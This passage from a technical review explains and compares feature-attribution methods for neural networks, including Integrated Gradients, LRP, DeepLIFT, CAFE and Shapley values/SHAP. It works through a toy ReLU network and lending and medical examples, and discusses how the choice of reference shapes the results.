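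Re3's contributions to a classifier's probabilities are less exact than Barua and colleagues claim. The classifier's raw scores are linear within a region, but the softmax function that converts them into probabilities is nonlinear. Re3 approximates contributions to the probability by multiplying contributions to the scores by the slope of the softmax. This also makes the contributions small when one class has a probability near 100%. With two classes, the slope is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and about 0.01 at 99%, so the same contribution to the score counts about 1/25 as much at 99%.

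### RENTT's decision trees

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, arrange the rules as a tree. Each level tests whether one hidden unit is active, and each leaf holds the rule for one region. A complete tree would double in width with every unit, so their method, RENTT, builds only the branches that cases in the data reach. Even so, they estimate that a network with 10,000 hidden units would need between 31 and 630 GB of memory.

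RENTT calculates an input's contribution by multiplying its value by its slope in the leaf, and keeps the constant separate. For a single case, this is gradient times input, which doesn't require a tree. The tree is more useful for summaries. For a global explanation, RENTT averages the absolute contributions within each region and then averages over the regions. Every region counts equally, so a region with one case has as much influence as a region with a thousand. This is questionable because cases can be spread so unevenly over regions.

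Monke and colleagues first tested RENTT on two functions with known slopes, |x| and 4x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃. It recovered the slopes of −1 and 1 for |x| and the slope of 4 for x₁ in the linear function. SHAP's contributions for |x| matched RENTT's after a shift of 0.5, because SHAP starts from the average output, 0.5, while RENTT starts from the region's constant, 0.

Monke and colleagues then compared the methods on real datasets, mostly using networks with hidden layers of 8 and 4 units. On classification tasks, RENTT's contributions differed from those of SHAP, LIME and a similar method, BreakDown, by 1,696% to 10,379% of their typical size. They conclude that the other methods "fail to reproduce known ground truth explanations".

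That conclusion is too strong, because the ground truth on these datasets is RENTT's own definition of a contribution. The methods start from different constants, and Monke and colleagues chose not to correct for this. RENTT also divides up a classifier's raw score. If the other methods divided up a probability, as they usually do, much of the gap would come from the difference in scale.

Another test applied each method to both the network and its tree. On most of the classification tasks, the two sets of contributions differed widely, by up to 278% for BreakDown, and Monke and colleagues treat this as evidence against the methods. But SHAP, LIME and BreakDown use only a model's outputs, so apart from random sampling, they must give the same contributions for two models whose outputs are the same everywhere. The differences more likely arise because these methods feed altered inputs to the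 model, and RENTT's tree has no branches for combinations of active units that don't occur in the data.

### Where exactness stops helping

The rule is valid only inside its region. In the example network, the rule at (2, 1) is 3x₁ + x₂ − 2. It correctly gives 4 for (2, 0), which is in the same region. For (0, 1) it gives −1, but the output there is 0 because both units are off. Setting x₁ to zero therefore lowers the output by 5, although the contribution of x₁ is 6.

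An input can move in any direction without changing the rule as long as it moves less than the distance to the nearest border. For a unit in the first hidden layer, the distance to its border is the absolute value of its total divided by the length of its weight vector. At (2, 1) this is 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 for h₁ and 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for h₂. The nearest point on a border is (1.5, 1.5), and beyond it the slopes change from (3, 1) to (2, 2).

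Barua and colleagues measured these distances for the iris flowers, with each input in standard deviations. In the network with one hidden layer, about 73% of the test flowers were within 0.5 of a border, and in the network with three hidden layers, 93% were. The second figure is only a rough guide because, for units in deeper layers, their formula measures distance using the previous layer's outputs instead of the flower's measurements.

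A nearby border isn't always a problem. The output is continuous across it, and the rules on either side may be almost the same, since they differ only by the paths through the unit that switches. To tell how quickly an explanation becomes inaccurate as the input changes, one would need to know both the distances to the borders and how much the slopes differ between neighboring regions.

Saturation is a more serious limitation, because it can make the contributions misleading even when the input stays fixed. In the earlier example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the rule at x = 2 is f(x) = 0·x + 1. This rule holds for every x above 1, but it gives x a contribution of zero, even though the output would fall from 1 to 0 if x were 0. If a lending network's score stops rising with income above $80,000, an applicant who earns $120,000 likewise gets an income contribution of zero, even if the network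 would reject the same applicant with no income.

Srinivas and Fleuret would assign the whole output of 1 to the output bias and nothing to the hidden unit's bias. They prefer this to using a reference input because the contributions then don't depend on the choice of reference. The arithmetic is correct, but it wouldn't help an applicant who wants to know why the network approved the loan. The slope was 1 from x = 0 to x = 1, and a method can give x credit only by using the slopes in that range, as Integrated Gradients does.

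## Comparing the input with a reference

Saturation also occurs in large networks. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* describes an image-recognition network that gave a photo of a fireboat a score of 0.999961 for the correct label. Gradient times input, summed over all the pixels, was only 0.000046. As the photo was gradually brightened from black, the score rose steeply and then flattened at about 20% of full brightness, so the gradients at full brightness were close to zero.

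### Averaging the slopes along a line

Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from the reference input x′ to the case x. It averages each variable's slope along the line and multiplies the average by the change in the variable:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α is the fraction of the line covered so far. As x goes from 0 to 2, the slope of f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in x, which is 2, gives x a contribution of 1, the whole rise in f.

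In the example network, the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) passes through the points (2α, α). Unit h₂ is active from the start, but h₁ has a total of 3α − 1 and becomes active only at α = 1/3. The gradient is therefore (1, −1) for the first third of the line and (3, 1) for the rest:

x₁: 2 · (⅓·1 + ⅔·3) = 14/3

x₂: 1 · (⅓·(−1) + ⅔·1) = 1/3

These add up to 5, as completeness requires. This always works because, by the chain rule, the output changes with α at a rate equal to the sum over all variables of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Adding up the contributions is the same as integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1, which gives the total change in the output, f(x) − f(x′). The slope is undefined at α = 1/3, where h₁ switches on, but a single point doesn't affect an integral.

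Software replaces the integral with an average over a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum of the contributions within 5% of the correct total. With 20 points, their formula gives contributions of 4.8 and 0.4 in the example, which add up to 5.2. They recommend checking the sum and using more points if it is too far from the correct total.

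### Passing the output back through the layers

Two years before Integrated Gradients, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, took a different approach. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and divides it among the units of the last hidden layer. It then divides each unit's share, or relevance, among that unit's own inputs, and continues until it reaches the input variables. Under the basic rule, input i receives this fraction of unit j's relevance:

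zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ + bⱼ)

Here zᵢⱼ is the input's value times its weight, and bⱼ is the unit's bias. A small number added to the denominator prevents division by zero.

At (2, 1), h₁ supplies 4 of the output and h₂ supplies 1. The total of h₁ is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, and the total of h₂ is 2 − 1 = 1. The rule divides the output as follows:

| Relevance | To x₁ | To x₂ | To the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 from h₁ | 4 | 2 | −2 |
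| 1 from h₂ | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 1 | −2 |

The contributions of 6 and 1 equal gradient times input. *What is relevant in a text document?* describes the main idea of LRP as conservation, meaning that the relevances in every layer add up to the output. In the example, the relevances of the inputs add up to the output only if we count the bias as an input.

Ancona and colleagues prove that the basic rule equals gradient times input in any network that uses only ReLU activation functions, as long as the small number in the denominator is negligible. The rule in effect replaces each activation function's slope with Oh's transformation rate, which is the unit's output divided by its total. For a ReLU, the slope and the rate are equal. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) confirms the match with gradient times input and also describes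 a variant, LRP-αβ, that divides positive and negative influences separately.

The equality doesn't hold for other activation functions. For tanh, which turns any number into a value between −1 and 1, a total of 2 gives a slope of 0.07 but a rate of 0.48. For a sigmoid, the rate becomes very large when the total is near zero. Ancona and colleagues found that the basic rule didn't produce meaningful attributions with sigmoid units.

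DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, passes back the difference between two outputs instead of a single output. It first runs the network on the reference and records each unit's total and output. Its Rescale rule then replaces each slope with a multiplier:

m = (change in the unit's output) / (change in the unit's total)

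Both changes run from the reference to the case. Between (0, 0) and (2, 1), the total of h₁ rises from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 2/3. The total and output of h₂ both rise from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. Adding up the paths as for a gradient, and multiplying by the change in each input, gives:

x₁: 2 · (1·⅔·2 + 1·1·1) = 14/3

x₂: 1 · (1·⅔·2 − 1·1·1) = 1/3

This matches the Integrated Gradients result but takes a single backward pass. Leaving the bias out of Oh's method also gave these numbers, because h₁ outputs zero at the reference.

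Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate another advantage of DeepLIFT over gradient times input with a single ReLU unit whose bias is −10. When the unit's input rises from just below 10 to just above, the contribution that gradient times input assigns to it jumps from 0 to about 10, and the bias is assigned −10. The contribution that DeepLIFT assigns to the input rises continuously from zero along with the output.

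### When the methods agree

Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule always agree in a network with one hidden layer and no activation function on the output. Along the straight line from the reference to the input, each hidden unit's total changes at a constant rate. The unit's average slope is therefore its change in output divided by its change in total, which is the Rescale rule's multiplier.

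A second hidden layer breaks this argument, because its units receive totals that have already passed through activation functions. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes the Rescale rule as Integrated Gradients applied one layer at a time. It multiplies the average slopes of successive layers, but the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages. Sundararajan and colleagues provide a good test case, two networks that have the same output for every input:

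p = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

q = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At (3, 1), both networks output 1. With (0, 0) as the reference, Integrated Gradients gives contributions of 1.5 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂ in both networks. The Rescale rule gives the same contributions for p, but 2 and −1 for q. In q, it multiplies average slopes of 2/3 and 1 along the path from x₁ to the output, although x₁ affects the output on only half of the line between the reference and the input.

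Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP also gives different answers for p and q. This is correct if LRP leaves the biases out of its denominators, and it then gives the same pairs as DeepLIFT. If the denominators include the biases, LRP equals gradient times input and gives 3 and −1 for both p and q.

In a ReLU network without biases, all four methods give the same contributions when the reference is all zeros. Doubling the inputs doubles every total, so no unit switches on or off along the line from zero, and the slopes never change. Koenen and Wright state that the Rescale rule equals gradient times input for a zero reference, but they don't mention the condition on biases. The example network shows that this condition is necessary, since a single bias makes the methods disagree (14/3 and 1/3 versus 6 and 1).

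The differences may be small in practice. Ancona and colleagues found a very high correlation between DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, except in networks that multiply units together, which ordinary dense networks don't do. Shrikumar and colleagues tested how well each method chose pixels to erase to turn one handwritten digit into another. Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which suggests that saturation was rare in their digit network, unlike in the fireboat example.

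### Inputs that cancel each other

*Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit that estimates the risk of a heart attack as ReLU(0.9·x₁ − x₂). The first input is 1 if the patient has chest pain, and the second is 1 if the pain gets worse with breathing and movement, which makes a heart attack less likely. For a patient with both, the total is −0.1 and the output is 0. With a reference of (0, 0), all the methods so far give both inputs a contribution of zero. But the output would be 0.9 without the second symptom, so a doctor who saw two zeros would wrongly conclude that neither symptom affected the estimate.

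DeepLIFT has a second rule for such cases, RevealCancel. At each unit, it separates the positive influences from the negative ones. It measures the effect of each group with and without the other and averages the two results. Here the positive group adds 0.9 by itself but nothing when the negative group is present, so chest pain gets 0.45 and the other symptom gets −0.45. In the example network, RevealCancel gives about 4.17 and 0.83 instead of 4.67 and 0.33.

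Researchers disagree about whether it is wrong to give an input a contribution of zero when the output depends on it. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with zeros as the reference, Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule give x₁ the entire output of 1 and x₂ zero. Shrikumar and colleagues call this misleading because both inputs matter to a minimum, and RevealCancel gives each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues find the choice between the first answer and an equal split, which Shapley values would give, "somewhat subjective". Lowering x₂ from 3 to 2 doesn't change the output, but lowering it to 0 reduces the output to 0. The first answer is therefore reasonable for someone asking about small changes in x₂, but not about removing it.

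Dejl and colleagues' method, CAFE (Conflict-Aware Feature-wise Explanations), gives a positive and a negative score to each variable and another pair to the biases. It keeps separate sums of the positive and negative influences on each unit, and a negative weight moves an influence from one sum to the other. At each activation function, a constant c between 0 and 1 sets how much of the canceled influence CAFE passes on. With c = 1, chest pain gets +0.9 and the other symptom gets −0.9.

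For the example network at (2, 1), with zeros as the reference, CAFE gives these scores:

| | Positive | Negative | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| x₂ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Biases | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The combined scores equal gradient times input, with the constant kept separate. But the row for x₂ also shows that x₂ raises the output through h₁ and lowers it through h₂, which no single number can show. The value of c makes no difference here because both units are active.

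When a unit is inactive, c can change the sign of a combined score. At (0.5, 0.2), where h₁ is off, the score of x₂ is −0.2 with c = 0, 0 with c = 0.5 and +0.2 with c = 1. Setting x₂ to zero would raise the output from 0.3 to 0.5, so the actual effect of x₂ is −0.2. With c = 1, the score counts x₂ as moving h₁ closer to switching on, although h₁ stays off whether x₂ is 0.2 or 0.

CAFE can also limit contributions that are much larger than any change in the output. *CAFE*, an earlier version of the paper (Dejl, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2023), gives an example with one GELU unit, a smooth relative of the ReLU. Integrated Gradients gave the two inputs scores of −5.66 and 5.77, although the second could raise the output by at most 0.16. CAFE with c = 0 gave −0.05 and 0.16. But with c = 1, it gave the first input a positive score of 49.16 and the second a negative score of the same size, because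 it counted influences that had canceled each other out.

In that paper's synthetic tests on ReLU networks, CAFE with c = 1 had typical errors of 0.35 to 0.52, compared with 2.06 to 3.18 for Integrated Gradients and at least 1.12 for every other competing method. The tests were favorable to CAFE because the data had cancellation built in, which is the kind of conflict CAFE targets.

The later paper used dense networks trained on seven real tabular datasets and measured the error in predicting the output from the contributions after changes to the input. On home-equity credit data, CAFE's error with c = 0.5 was 14% lower than that of the best comparably fast method for smaller changes, and 17% lower for larger ones. On the other six datasets, its advantage was always less than 8%. On average, 49% of the units in these networks were inactive despite receiving non-zero inputs, and Dejl and colleagues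 count all of them as in conflict. This may overestimate the number in conflict, since a unit is also inactive if all its inputs push its total down. Only user studies, which Dejl and colleagues acknowledge are still needed, could show whether people understand a model better with two scores per variable.

### The reference decides much of the answer

Changing the reference can change the contributions much more than changing the method. The following table applies Integrated Gradients to the same case, (2, 1), from four references:

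| Reference | Output there | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 4.67 | 0.33 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 |

If the reference is (0, 1), only x₁ changes, so it gets the whole difference of 5; if the reference is (2, 0), only x₂ changes, so it gets the whole difference of 1. An input with the same value in the case and the reference always has a contribution of zero, because the formula multiplies by the change in that input. For example, if the reference is the average applicant, income contributes zero for someone with exactly average income, however strongly income affects the network's output.

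Zeros are the most common reference, but their meaning depends on how the data are coded. If an image's black background is stored as zeros, a reference of zeros is an empty picture, so the comparison measures what the drawn shape adds. Ancona and colleagues scaled their digit images from −1 for the background to 1 for the strokes, so zero meant medium gray. They consider zero "reasonable, although arbitrary". If a lender subtracts the average of each variable from its data, a reference of zeros represents the average applicant.

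With the average input as the reference, the contributions explain why an applicant's score differs from that of someone with average values, but such a person may not exist. If 40% of applicants own a home and ownership is coded as 0 or 1, the average value is 0.4, and the network may not have been trained on any such input.

Using samples of the data as references avoids this problem, because each reference is a real case. Koenen and Wright describe Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that uses a distribution of references instead of one. Suppose the data consist of the two cases (0, 1) and (2, 0). Averaging their rows in the table, (5, 0) and (0, 1), gives contributions of 2.5 and 0.5, which add up to 3, the difference between 5 and the average output of 2. Using the average input, (1, 0.5), as the reference gives 3 and 0.5, which add up to 3.5, because its output is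 1.5 instead of 2. Averaging over samples therefore explains why this applicant's score differs from the average score, rather than from the score for the average input. It also requires more computation, and the average hides how much the individual comparisons differ.

Some subjects need a specially constructed reference. For networks that classify DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues used the expected frequencies of the four letters, or shuffled copies of the sequence being explained. A shuffled copy has the same letters in a different order, so the contributions show the effect of the order. They advise asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

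Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference for which the network's output is near zero, so that the contributions add up to roughly the output being explained. They add that the reference should contain no signal. A photo of a microscope, altered imperceptibly so that its score for "elephant" is zero, would meet the first condition, but the contributions to another image's "elephant" score would then partly reflect the microscope.

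### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues defend Integrated Gradients with axioms, which are properties that any good attribution method should have. They chose this approach because the experimental tests they considered couldn't separate errors of the attribution method from errors of the model or effects of altering the data. Besides completeness, they use the following:

| Axiom | Requirement |
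|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the case and the reference differ in one variable and have different outputs, that variable's contribution isn't zero. |
| Dummy | A variable that never affects the output gets zero. |
| Implementation invariance | Networks with the same output for every input get the same contributions. |
| Linearity | If a network is a weighted sum of two others, its contributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. |
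| Symmetry | If swapping two variables never changes the output, and they have equal values in both the case and the reference, they get equal contributions. |

Gradient times input fails sensitivity when the output is saturated, and DeepLIFT fails implementation invariance, as p and q show. Integrated Gradients satisfies all of the axioms, but so do some other methods. The argument for preferring it is based on its path, which is a straight line from the reference to the case. Any path between the two that doesn't reverse direction in any variable gives a complete attribution. In the example, changing x₁ before x₂ gives contributions of 4 and 1, and the opposite order gives 5 and 0. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among single paths, only the straight line satisfies symmetry for every function. They acknowledge that averages over several paths, including Shapley values, can satisfy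 it too.

In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that others have found counterexamples to the 2017 paper's uniqueness claims. They then give four sets of axioms, each of which singles out Integrated Gradients within a class of methods. One set consists of linearity, completeness, dummy and symmetric monotonicity. The mathematical case for the straight line is therefore still strong if one accepts the axioms.

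But every axiom assumes that a reference has already been chosen. The theory comes from economics, where it is used to divide the cost of a project among participants according to their demands. The reference there is zero demand, which has an obvious meaning, whereas a loan applicant with zero for every variable doesn't. The contributions in all four rows of the table of references satisfy every axiom, yet the contribution of x₁ ranges from 0 to 5. The advice to choose a reference with an output near zero doesn't identify a single reference either, because (0, 0) and (0, 1) both have an output of zero but give different contributions. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that studies should report the reference along with the results. A lender would also need to justify its choice, for example by explaining why it compared a rejected applicant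 with the average applicant instead of people it had approved.

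## Removing inputs and Shapley values

Another way to measure an input's contribution is to remove the input and see how the output changes. This works for any model we can run on altered inputs, even if its weights and gradients are unavailable. But the effect of removing one input often depends on which others are present.

### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces one input with its reference value, runs the network again and takes the drop in the output as that input's contribution. In the example network at (2, 1), with zeros as the reference, replacing x₁ lowers the output from 5 to 0, and replacing x₂ lowers it from 5 to 4. The contributions are therefore 5 and 1, which add up to 6 although the output is 5.

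The extra unit is the interaction between x₁ and x₂. Removing either input removes it, so occlusion counts it twice. If we instead start at the reference, adding x₁ alone raises the output by 4 and adding x₂ alone doesn't change it, so the interaction isn't counted.

Occlusion can also miss inputs that matter. Suppose a lender's network approves anyone who has a guarantor or a large deposit, and computes f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), where each input is 1 if the applicant has the item and 0 otherwise. For an applicant with both, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so both contributions are zero, even though the applicant would be rejected with neither.

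### Averaging over every order

Shapley values deal with both problems by averaging. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in game theory in 1951 as a way to divide the gains of a group among its members. To apply them to a network, we put the inputs in some order, switch them one at a time from their reference values to their values in the case, and record how much each switch changes the output. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that input is switched, taken over all possible orders.

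Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, write this as a sum over subsets:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

Here n is the number of inputs, S runs over every subset that leaves out input i, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, every fraction is ½. The example has outputs of f(0, 0) = 0, f(2, 0) = 4, f(0, 1) = 0 and f(2, 1) = 5, so:

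φ₁ = ½ · (4 − 0) + ½ · (5 − 0) = 4.5

φ₂ = ½ · (0 − 0) + ½ · (5 − 4) = 0.5

These add up to 5. Completeness always holds, because the changes within each order add up to the difference between the case and the reference.

Shapley values are the only division that satisfies completeness, symmetry, linearity and the dummy axiom. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, relied on a uniqueness result of this kind when they introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Sundararajan and Najmi object that the result applies only once someone has defined v, and that researchers define v in several ways that give very different contributions. They prove uniqueness for the version above, in which absent inputs take the values of one fixed reference, but someone still has to choose that reference, as with Integrated Gradients.

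### What one number per input hides

Subtracting the two inputs' separate effects from the output leaves the interaction:

f(2, 1) − f(2, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0) = 5 − 4 − 0 + 0 = 1

Shapley values split this unit equally, so x₁ contributes its separate effect of 4 plus 0.5, and x₂ contributes its separate effect of 0 plus 0.5. Shapley values would likewise split an interaction among three inputs into equal thirds, one for each input.

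An equal split seems fair, but the result doesn't show that there was anything to split. Compare the lender above with a stricter one that requires both a guarantor and a deposit, and computes f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). For an applicant with both:

| Lender requires | Output with both | Output with one | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either item | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | −1 |
| Both items | 1 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |

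The Shapley values are identical, but an applicant who lost the guarantor would keep the loan from the first lender and lose it from the second.

The natural fix is to report interactions separately. For the example network, this gives 4 for x₁, 0 for x₂ and 1 for the pair, which is enough to work out the output for all four combinations. But the number of pairs grows quickly. Katakam's network has 20 inputs and 190 pairs, while an image with 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs. With more than two inputs, the interaction of a pair can also depend on which other inputs are present, so a single number per pair has to be an average too. Describing 20 inputs fully would take a number for every non-empty subset, or 1,048,575 numbers for each applicant.

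The next table shows the results for the example at (2, 1), where the output to explain is 5. Methods that need a reference use zeros.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garson's algorithm | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Olden's connection weights | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Gradient | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Gradient times input, RENTT, LRP (basic rule, biases counted) | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| CAFE, combined scores | 6 | 1 | 7 |
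| Oh's method, biases counted | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Oh's method, biases left out | 4.67 | 0.33 | 5 |
| XWP, untrained weights of zero | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| XWPᶜ, untrained weights of zero | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Occlusion | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.67 | 0.33 | 5 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 4.67 | 0.33 | 5 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel rule | 4.17 | 0.83 | 5 |
| Shapley values | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

Every result that adds up to 5 gives x₁ at least 4 and x₂ at least 0, which are their separate effects. These results differ only in how they divide the interaction. Integrated Gradients gives x₂ one third of it, Shapley values give x₂ one half, and RevealCancel gives x₂ five sixths. Gradient times input assigns 6 to x₁, which is more than x₁ adds to the output in either order.

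### What "absent" means

So far, an absent input has taken its reference value. SHAP usually compares the case with a whole dataset instead, in one of two main ways. The first fills in the absent inputs from randomly chosen cases, whether or not they make sense in combination with the present ones. This gives marginal Shapley values, also called interventional Shapley values. The second, conditioning, fills in the absent inputs only from cases that match the present ones.

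The choice matters whenever inputs are correlated. Suppose a network computes f = x₁, and a second input x₂ is always an exact copy of x₁. Both have an average of 0, and the case is (1, 1). The average output for each subset of present inputs is:

| Present | Independent drawing | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only when x₂ alone is present. Independent drawing then fills in x₁ at random, which gives an average of 0, whereas conditioning on x₂ = 1 forces x₁ to be 1 as well. The Shapley values are (1, 0) with independent drawing and (½, ½) with conditioning, so conditioning gives half the credit to an input that the network ignores.

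Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a binary version of this example to argue for independent drawing. They treat the network as a device whose inputs cause its output. To find the effect of one input, they argue, we should set it to a value and leave the others alone, even if the inputs are correlated in the outside world. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP by conditioning and used independent drawing only as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues consider independent drawing correct and the conditional definition wrong, and they wanted to stop others from changing the software to match that definition.

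Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten variables, and it used only three. Conditioning still gave the other seven non-zero contributions. An auditor checking that a model ignores a variable could therefore wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

They also point out a practical problem with conditioning on the data directly. If nobody else in the data has exactly the applicant's income, age or debt, fixing any one of these leaves only the applicant. Whichever input comes first in an order then gets the whole difference from the average, so averaged over all orders, the inputs get equal contributions. Counting similar values as matches avoids this, but someone has to decide how similar they must be.

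*Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves that conditioning can dilute contributions and even reverse their signs. If an input that the model uses has m − 1 copies, its contribution falls to 1/m of its original value. If a lender recorded income in five equivalent forms, each would therefore receive a fifth of the original contribution. The sign of an unused input's contribution can also differ between two datasets for the same network. For example, if f = x₁ and the inputs follow a joint normal distribution with means of 0, standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of ρ, the contribution of x₂ at (1, 1) is ρ/2. This is 0.25 for a correlation of 0.5 and −0.25 for a correlation of −0.5.

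The main argument for conditioning is that independent drawing runs the network on implausible inputs. It might combine one applicant's age of 19 with another's 30 years of employment. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional Shapley values, objects that the model was not trained on such combinations and that its output for them has little practical relevance. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates this with two correlated inputs, where some of the points used for the averages lie well outside the training data.

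For dense networks, this objection is serious. If x₂ is always a copy of x₁, the training data can't distinguish between the following functions, because all of them output 1 at (1, 1) and agree on every real case:

| Function | Independent drawing | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (1, 0) | (½, ½) |
| x₂ | (0, 1) | (½, ½) |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| 10x₁ − 9x₂ | (10, −9) | (½, ½) |

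Which one a network learns may depend on its random starting weights, so retraining the network can change the contributions computed by independent drawing. Independent drawing can also give implausibly large contributions to highly correlated inputs, as the last row shows. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas and colleagues favored conditioning for risk management for this reason.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between independent drawing and conditioning depends on the application. They compared the two on credit risk and biological discovery, and a different one did better in each. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* recommends independent drawing for explaining the model and conditioning for exploring relationships in the data. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) illustrates the difference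 with body mass index and weight, which are strongly correlated. Independent drawing can show which of the two a model uses, which helps with debugging, while conditioning spreads the credit over both and can reveal hidden dependencies.

Independent drawing seems the better default for explaining a network. Conditioning gives the same answer for the four functions in the table, although they compute their outputs differently, so it can't be faithful to all of them. Independent drawing can still produce implausible inputs, but replacing strongly correlated inputs as a group can reduce this problem. In the example of the copy, the group's contribution is 1 under both definitions and for all four functions.

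A compromise is to use only realistic combinations of inputs. *RelShap* (2026) describes a version that trains a second model to recognize unrealistic combinations and leaves them out, but the contributions then depend on how good the second model is. Another option is to draw each absent input separately, which also breaks the correlations among the absent inputs and makes unrealistic combinations even more common. Even so, analysts in the study reported in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) rated this variant the clearest.

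Even with uncorrelated inputs, comparing a case with a dataset can give results that look unfair. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂, where each input is 1 or 2, and 90% of cases have x₁ = 2 but only 50% have x₂ = 2. At (2, 2), the contributions of x₁ and x₂ are 0.1 and 0.5. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry, since the function treats the inputs alike and their values are equal. Janzing and colleagues disagree, arguing convincingly that the contributions explain why the output differs from the average, and x₂ is farther from its average than x₁ is.

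### How SHAP software estimates the values

Computing Shapley values directly from the formula requires the output for every subset of inputs, and Katakam's network has 1,048,576 subsets. Filling in each subset's absent inputs from 100 cases would take about 105 million runs of the network to explain one output.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses the fact that Shapley values are also the solution of a weighted regression. Each subset T is one observation, and the regression looks for contributions whose sum over the inputs in T is as close as possible to v(T) − v(∅), the change in output that those inputs produce. Janzing and colleagues give the weight of a subset as

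(n − 1) / [ C(n, |T|) · |T| · (n − |T|) ]

where C(n, |T|) is the number of subsets of that size. For the empty and full subsets, this divides by zero. In practice, the regression has to match them exactly, which guarantees completeness. In the example, the other two subsets have outputs of 4 and 0, and the contributions must add up to 5. The closest fit adds 0.5 to each, which gives 4.5 and 0.5.

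With many inputs, KernelSHAP saves time by sampling subsets instead of using all of them. The weights are largest for very small and very large subsets. With 20 inputs, a one-input subset has 48,620 times the weight of a ten-input subset. The estimates vary from run to run, and their accuracy depends on the number of samples. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues note in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) that KernelSHAP typically uses independent drawing. Conditioning would take more work because, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), it requires estimating how the absent inputs are distributed for arbitrary subsets of present ones.

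LIME also fits a linear model, but it gives more weight to altered copies that are closer to the case. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) describes LIME as a local approximation of the model around one prediction. Suppose that, in the example, LIME makes the copies by setting inputs to zero and halves a copy's weight for each input changed. The slopes for switching the inputs on are then 4.67 and 0.67, which add up to 5.33. If the weights fell off much faster, the slopes would approach the occlusion results, 5 and 1. With equal weights, the slopes would match the Shapley values, 4.5 and 0.5, although the fitted line would give 4.75 at (2, 1) instead of 5. The user's choice of weights therefore affects how much of the interaction each input gets.

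DeepSHAP uses the structure of the network to avoid sampling subsets. It computes Shapley values for small components, such as a single activation function, and combines them by passing multipliers backward as DeepLIFT does. An activation function with one input has only one possible order, so its multiplier is the same as under the Rescale rule. In the example, DeepSHAP gives 4.67 and 0.33 instead of 4.5 and 0.5. It is fast and can average the results over many reference cases. But DeepSHAP's error, unlike KernelSHAP's, doesn't shrink with more computation, because the Shapley values of the parts don't generally combine into the Shapley values of the whole.

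### Explaining a network with a random forest

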